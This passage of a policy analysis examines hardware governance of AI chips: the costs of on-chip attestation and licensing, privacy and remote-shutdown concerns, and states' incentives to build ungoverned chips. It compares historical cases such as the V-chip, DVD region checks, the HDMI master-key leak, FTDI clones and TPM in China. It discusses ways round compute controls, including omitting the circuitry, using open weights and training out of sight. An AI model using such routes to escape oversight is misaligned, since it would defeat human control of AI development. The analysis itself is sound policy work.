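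An ungoverned chip is less useful to a firm that needs another company's model, because the model's owner can encrypt the weights so that only particular registered chips can decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. The firm could use the model privately on those chips but could not copy it elsewhere or remove its safeguards. This works across borders and without a law, and model owners have their own reason to adopt it because it protects the weights from theft.

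An attestation requirement depends on model owners being willing to turn customers away. If several companies sell similar models, one may choose not to require attestation. Ansari also notes that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. For a firm that can manage with an open model, r may be close to zero.

A developer that owns its chips, data centres and models does not depend on anyone who could refuse to serve it. Outsiders might still put pressure on it when it releases a model. Aarne and Petrie suggest that observers could match every public model to a verified training run, which would expose any model trained out of sight. They expect that as training gets more expensive, companies will become less willing to pay for models they cannot release. That reasoning does not apply to a government that wants a model for military use, or to a company that can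 profit from using one internally.

### What the circuitry would cost

The more governance circuitry costs a buyer, the more the buyer gains from a chip without it. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent ordinarily, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent with high-level support. These are design targets, not estimates of what FlexHEG would cost. On a $69,000 processor, 5 per cent is $3,450. If avoiding that cost were the only benefit, a $9 million respin would pay for itself after about 2,600 chips.

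Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting all the traffic on the H100's fast links to other processors would take about 3 per cent of its computing power, and that encrypting its memory traffic as well would take another 11 per cent. Dedicated circuits could reduce both figures, and memory inside the enclosure may not need encryption.

An enclosure would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip, and operators could not easily open it for repairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a few failures would not matter. Petrie warns that a faulty security block could stop a legitimate owner's chip from working, though he thinks ordinary chip testing can control that risk.

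The main argument offered to chipmakers is that the circuitry could win them customers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that governments would have less reason to ban exports if they could tell how buyers used the chips. CNAS recommends that the US Commerce Department promise access to export markets to companies that build in specified features. A chipmaker that earned half of a $69,000 price as profit and absorbed the whole $3,450 cost would need to sell about 11 per cent more chips to make the same total profit. O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before lifting any controls.

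### Privacy

O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use these mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Companies may also worry about exposing trade secrets, since a developer's training methods are often its most valuable knowledge.

CNAS argues that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor "back doors". The user would make a specific claim, such as how much computation a training run took, and the hardware would let someone else check it. In FlexHEG, the guarantee processor would examine the details inside the enclosure and release only the conclusion. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be open source so that anyone can look for hidden functions.

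How convincing this is depends on the rule. Confirming a chip's identity or approximate location reveals little about the owner's work, but it is much harder to confirm how somebody trained a model without revealing private details. Petrie and Aarne say that developers could share logs of their work with auditors in an early version, and that automatic checks that keep the details private would come later. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

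Even a simple licence check sends some data out. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes and concedes that this could worry the operators of data centres with no outside connection. If 10,000 blocks each sent a 128-bit number, every renewal would send out 160 kilobytes.

### Control from abroad

A government that imports its chips may object more to the licence than to the monitoring. Petrie suggests that licences could last for days, long enough to restore a broken connection. A foreign authoriser that stopped issuing them could then shut down a country's AI chips within days. Ansari calls the power to disable chips remotely "a single point of geopolitical leverage" and expects many states to reject it.

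Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system for controlling computation would have significant potential for abuse. One of their answers is chips that can verify claims but not enforce rules, which would give governments no new coercive power. If the chips did enforce rules, several major states would have to approve each change, so that no country could use the rules for its own ends. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

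Aarne and Petrie also suggest that rival blocs that do not trust each other's hardware could each make their own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every AI chip would carry both processors and lock if their outputs differed, so a secret back door in one would be useless without the other. They suggest that the duplication might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent, which they consider tolerable. They warn, however, that using several processors may make it easier for a single compromised one to sabotage the chip. The design therefore addresses fears of spying better than fears of a shutdown.

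These objections matter for omission because they give a state a reason other than price to make ungoverned chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development. Refusing access to chips without attestation could have the same effect, because a country that was shut out would have a reason to build its own chips, data centres and models. Once it had them, refusals would no longer hurt it.

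Petrie and colleagues think an international agreement could hold even though states with chip factories could leave it. In their model, it is stable under three conditions: a state that breaks away has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that follows, an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power. A simplified calculation shows why those numbers are close to the limit. If keeping the balance is worth 1, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing, a state that breaks away can expect

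0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.01

which is about the same as staying. If its leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent, the result is 1.10 and they would do better to leave. The chance of winning depends on how soon other states notice, so a country that could make ungoverned chips in secret for a year would have more reason to try.

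## Earlier rules that required functions in chips

Governments and industry bodies have required particular functions in chips before, mostly ones that cost a few dollars or less. These rules are the closest evidence on whether makers leave out a function because leaving it out is cheap. The cases of the V-chip in American televisions, copy protection in DVD players and HDMI devices, cloned USB chips, and security chips in Chinese computers differ mainly in who could enforce the rule and how.

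### The V-chip in American televisions

The V-chip lets parents block programmes by their rating. Broadcasters transmit the rating as a code with the picture, and the television blacks out the screen and mutes the sound if a parent has blocked that rating. In 1996 Congress required the V-chip feature in televisions with screens of 13 inches or more. In *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, required it in half of each manufacturer's models by July 1999 and in the rest by January 2000.

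Manufacturers would have saved money by leaving the V-chip out. *V-Chip and TV Ratings* (Smith, 1998), a briefing for Congress, lists cost estimates from pennies to $40 a set. The manufacturers' trade association expected perhaps $5 to $20, according to CBS News' *V-Chips For The Next Generation*. Smith noted that engineers could adapt the chips that already handled closed captions, which makes the lower estimates more plausible.

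The FCC did not require manufacturers to test the blocking feature, because they could easily confirm compliance while designing a set, but it kept the power to ask for documents. It also refused to exempt televisions in hotels and hospitals. The 1998 rule did not cover tuner boards sold without a screen, but in 2004 the FCC extended the requirement to digital tuners sold that way.

From 15 March 2006, digital sets also had to be able to adapt if the rating system changed. Many sets lacked this ability, but viewers could not have noticed because the ratings had stayed the same since 1997. The FCC's *DTV V-Chip Enforcement Actions* lists twelve actions involving eleven companies, including LG, Panasonic and Philips, between November 2007 and July 2009. According to the FCC's *Proview Technology, Inc* (2008), the action against Proview began with a complaint in July 2007, and the company had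 kept shipping deficient sets for about 18 months after the deadline.

The FCC proposed fines for sets that could not block programmes, rising from $12.50 a set on the smallest shipments to $62.50 a set above 50,000. If leaving out the V-chip saved $5 to $20 a set, a $62.50 fine would cancel the saving once the chance of paying it reached 8 to 32 per cent. For sets that could block programmes but not adapt to new ratings, the FCC proposed $25,000 per model. It could fine a company only for violations in the previous year, so slow detection reduced the penalty.

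The FCC asked Funai, a Japanese manufacturer, whether its sets could block programmes. Funai answered "No", and the FCC proposed a fine of $7,745,687. On the FCC's scale, that implies between 124,000 and 140,000 sets, depending on how the steps apply. Funai then explained that it had read the question too literally, and that its sets could block programmes and lacked only the ability to adapt. Under the settlement in the FCC's *Funai Corporation, Inc* (2008), it paid $335,000, or about $2.50 a set, and agreed to file compliance reports, offer fixes to customers and upgrade the software of sets still in stock. Since software could supply the missing function, Funai had probably saved very little by omitting it.

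Other companies also paid modest sums. The April 2008 settlements totaled more than $3.4 million, according to the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Adopts DTV V-Chip Consent Decrees Totaling Over $3.4 Million* (2008), and the trade magazine TWICE counted seven manufacturers, for an average of about $490,000 each. LG or Panasonic could easily have paid that. The greater threat was that federal law barred them from shipping non-compliant sets at all, and they could not replace American sales elsewhere. The FCC's list ends in 2009. Manufacturers may have complied from then on, or the FCC may have stopped looking.

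Few buyers had a reason to want a television without the V-chip, because the owner decides whether to turn it on. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001) found that 40 per cent of parents owned a set with one. Of those owners, 53 per cent did not know they had it and 17 per cent had used it to block programmes. In April 2026 the FCC (2026) was still asking whether the public knew what the V-chip could do. The requirement has lasted more than 25 years, but it has never restricted owners against their will, as governance circuitry would.

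### Copy protection in DVD players and HDMI devices

Film studios and electronics companies wrote most of the rules for DVD players themselves. Studios scrambled their films, and a player needed a secret key to unscramble them. Manufacturers got keys by signing a licence with the DVD Copy Control Association, an industry body. The licence required each player to check a region code, so that a disc sold in the United States would not play on a machine sold in Europe, where the film might come out months later.

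Leaving out the region check cost almost nothing. A DVD player compares a number on the disc with a number in its own memory, and a manufacturer that sold the same hardware worldwide already set that number at the factory. On many players, a sequence of buttons on the remote control changed the region or turned the check off. The Apex AD-600A, a cheap Chinese-made player sold in American shops in 2000, had a hidden menu that could do this and also switch off a signal that spoiled videotape copies. Apex removed the menu from later units after it became widely known.

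Buyers wanted region-free players because they gave access to more films, sometimes earlier or at a lower price. In 2000 some studios began adding a check to American discs so that they would play only on machines that reported the American code, and not on machines set to accept every region. Owners got around the check by setting their players to the American code. The code a player reported was unsigned, so the disc could not verify it. Requiring attestation for access avoids this weakness as long as the signing keys stay secret.

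Legal support for the region check varied by country. Many countries made it illegal to bypass copy protection, but Australia in 2006 and New Zealand in 2008 wrote their copyright laws so that the ban did not cover region checks on legitimate discs. A region-free player could therefore be legal to buy there even if it breached the industry's licence.

The scrambling was harder to avoid, because a player without a key could not show the film. It still went unbroken for only about three years. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs without a licence, after one company failed to hide the key in its playback software well enough. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal court in New York barred a hacker magazine from distributing DeCSS. In 2003 Norwegian courts acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, who had helped write the program as a teenager.

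The association could still enforce the licence against companies that had signed it. In 2004 it sued Kaleidescape, an American company whose home servers stored copies of customers' discs, for breach of contract. The two sides settled ten years later. Established manufacturers kept buying licences even though DeCSS had made the keys easy to obtain.

HDMI, the cable standard that links players to televisions, uses a stronger version of the same idea. Before a player sends protected video, the two devices exchange identifiers and use their secret keys to confirm that both have a licence. An Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection, sells the licences and can blacklist a device whose keys have leaked. The original system generated every device's keys from one master key, and researchers warned in 2001 that anyone with the keys of about forty devices could work out the master key.

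In September 2010 someone anonymously published the master key, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone could then generate working device keys. Blacklisting no longer helped, because a cheat could replace a blacklisted key in moments. In 2011 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed that a reprogrammable board costing about €200, placed between a player and a television, could recover the unprotected video.

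Major television brands nevertheless kept their licences. They sold openly in countries where bypassing copy protection was illegal, and Intel had said it would use the law against anyone who built products with the leaked key. Smaller sellers offered adapters that removed the protection. The licensing body later moved 4K equipment to a newer system in which each receiver has its own certified key, so extracting the key from one television no longer helps to reconstruct the keys of other devices.

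High compliance among manufacturers was not enough for the studios, because one person with one unprotected copy can put a film online for everybody. A small number of non-compliant devices therefore caused much of the damage. A cap on the largest AI training run has a similar weakness.

### Cloned USB chips

FTDI, a Scottish chip company, makes the FT232, which connects older kinds of electronic equipment to a computer's USB port. Hackaday's *Watch That Windows Update* calls it "probably one of the most cloned pieces of silicon on Earth". No government required anything of these chips. The clones lacked FTDI's permission, and the only regular check on them was FTDI's driver, the software through which Windows communicates with the chip.

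A copier did not need to reconstruct FTDI's circuit. In 2014 Zeptobars, a site that photographs the insides of chips, opened a genuine FT232 and a fake and found quite different designs. The fake was a small general-purpose processor programmed to imitate FTDI's chip. It also used FTDI's identification number, so Windows loaded FTDI's driver for it.

Such a simple chip can use a very old node, where a mask set costs around $100,000 or less. The genuine part sold for a few dollars. If the whole design cost $1 million and each clone undercut the genuine part by $1, the copier would recover its costs after a million chips under the break-even rule. Engineers used the part in products ranging from hobby boards to test equipment.

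In August 2014 FTDI released a driver that disabled clones of its chips. The driver sent a command that changed a clone's product number to zero but that genuine chips ignored. According to SparkFun's *FTDI Drivers and Counterfeit Chips*, the clone kept the new number, so it stopped working on other computers too, whatever their operating system. An owner might be able to restore the number, but any Windows machine with the new driver would erase it again.

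The driver reached many users through Windows Update that October, and FTDI withdrew it within days. Hackaday's *FTDI Screws Up, Backs Down* (2014) reported that Microsoft rolled back two versions and that FTDI planned a replacement that would not work with clones but would leave them intact. Early in 2016, FTDI introduced a new driver that, according to Hackaday, made clones output the text "NON GENUINE DEVICE FOUND!" in place of the data the equipment expected.

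Most of the people this hurt had not chosen a clone, because genuine and fake chips are hard to tell apart and a manufacturer might unknowingly buy fakes from a distributor. Hackaday pointed out that medical and industrial equipment could have failed after a routine update. The copiers had already been paid. A rule that switched off ungoverned AI chips after sale would risk the same anger if honest buyers owned some of them. However, a large data-centre operator can check its suppliers far more carefully than a hobbyist.

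FTDI also had no control over the driver that Linux uses, and Linux developers soon added support for chips whose number FTDI had set to zero. Manufacturers that wanted a cheap part did not need a fake, because the Chinese company WCH sells a rival chip, the CH340, with its own driver. FTDI could therefore make imitation less attractive but could not keep cheap substitutes off the market.

### Security chips in Chinese computers

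The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that stores a computer's keys, records which software ran at start-up and can attest to that record. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry association, writes its specification. From 2007 the US Defense Department required a TPM in new computers it bought, where the technology was available.

China took the opposite position. Rules from 1999 banned the sale of foreign encryption products and allowed only products that the state's encryption authority had approved. Computer makers shipped Chinese versions of their machines without a TPM or with it switched off. This cost them very little because the TPM was usually a separate part on the main circuit board, which they could omit without changing the processor or its masks, and because Windows at that time ran without one.

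In December 2007 China's encryption authority published a specification for its own security chip, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). The TCM did much the same work as the foreign security function it replaced, but used Chinese encryption methods, which gave China control over the cryptography. Lenovo and other Chinese companies soon sold computers that contained the chip, and foreign manufacturers that wanted to sell to Chinese government buyers had to accommodate it.

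The international standard later moved towards China's. TPM 2.0, which the Trusted Computing Group published in 2014, lets manufacturers choose among encryption methods, including the Chinese ones. Chinese companies now make TPM 2.0 chips. In 2017 Microsoft announced an edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government that let the government use its own encryption.

In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold in the country would have to use WAPI, a Chinese alternative to the security method in ordinary Wi-Fi. Foreign suppliers would have had to work with Chinese companies that held its technical details. The United States objected, chipmakers threatened to stop supplying the equipment, and China suspended the requirement in 2004, before it took effect.

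### What best predicts compliance

The table separates region checks from HDMI protection because they had different results.

| Case | Cost of omission | Who checked | Control of a market | Control of a key or licence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip | None; saved pennies to $40 a set | FCC, sometimes after complaints | US government | None | Broad compliance; FCC corrected gaps |
| DVD region check | Almost none | Licensing body and studios | Weak; laws differed | Industry licence | Region-free players common |
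| HDMI protection | Low once the master key leaked | Licensing body and the connected device | Partial, through copyright law | Strong until 2010 | Major brands complied; some small sellers did not |
| FTDI clones | A cheap new chip | FTDI's Windows driver | None | Driver software, but no secret key | Clones stayed common |
| TPM in China | Almost none | Chinese encryption authority | Chinese government | State approval of encryption | Makers followed the Chinese rule |

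Leaving the function out was cheap in every case, so the cost of omission cannot explain why the results differ. The cases count against the idea that a cheap omission is enough to defeat a rule. Somebody usually did leave the function out, as one would expect if masks are cheap, but in the V-chip's case the omission did not last. None of these cases shows whether compliance elsewhere would have been better if omission had been expensive.

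Control of a market is the explanation that best fits the results. Companies that wanted to sell televisions in the United States or computers in China followed the local rule, even though building a non-compliant product required no secret key. The TPM is the most persuasive example because the same industry met opposite demands at the same time, supplying the chip to the American military and omitting it for Chinese customers. This power had limits. China's market was also large in 2004, but its government gave way on WAPI when foreign suppliers and the United States resisted together.

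The HDMI leak comes closest to isolating the effect of the secret key. Before September 2010 a manufacturer needed a licence to get working keys. The leak removed that need but did not change copyright law or the major brands' dependence on open sales. The brands went on paying for licences, so the key's secrecy was probably not why they had complied. The leaked key was more useful to sellers with less to lose. This kind of protection also works only while the key stays secret. The DVD system lost its protection because one key was carelessly hidden, and the HDMI system depended on a single master key.

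FTDI had the least success, since it could not shut copiers out of a market and had no secret they needed. Its driver still gave it some power, because clones were useful on Windows only while the driver accepted them. An AI chipmaker whose customers depend on its software would have similar power over clones of its products, and a similar problem if an independent driver worked just as well.

Buyers' motives explain the outcomes almost as well as market control does. Buyers had little reason to avoid the V-chip, since they could leave it off, but strong reasons to avoid region checks, which stopped them from watching discs they had paid for. Because both explanations fit the V-chip's success and the failure of region checks, these cases cannot show which mattered more. To an honest owner, governance circuitry that only reported a chip's location would be more like the V-chip, while a licence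 that could expire would be more like a region check.

Four cases are too few to test the three proposed causes statistically. Even if each cause is simply high or low, there are eight possible combinations, and the cases include none of the four with a high cost of omission. Historians of technology also remember conspicuous rules better than obscure ones, so the sample leaves out functions that manufacturers quietly included or dropped. The evidence supports only the limited claim that a government that controls a large market can usually get companies to include a cheap function if they need to sell there openly.

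In all four cases outsiders could buy the products and examine them. None involved a maker that produced chips only for its own use.
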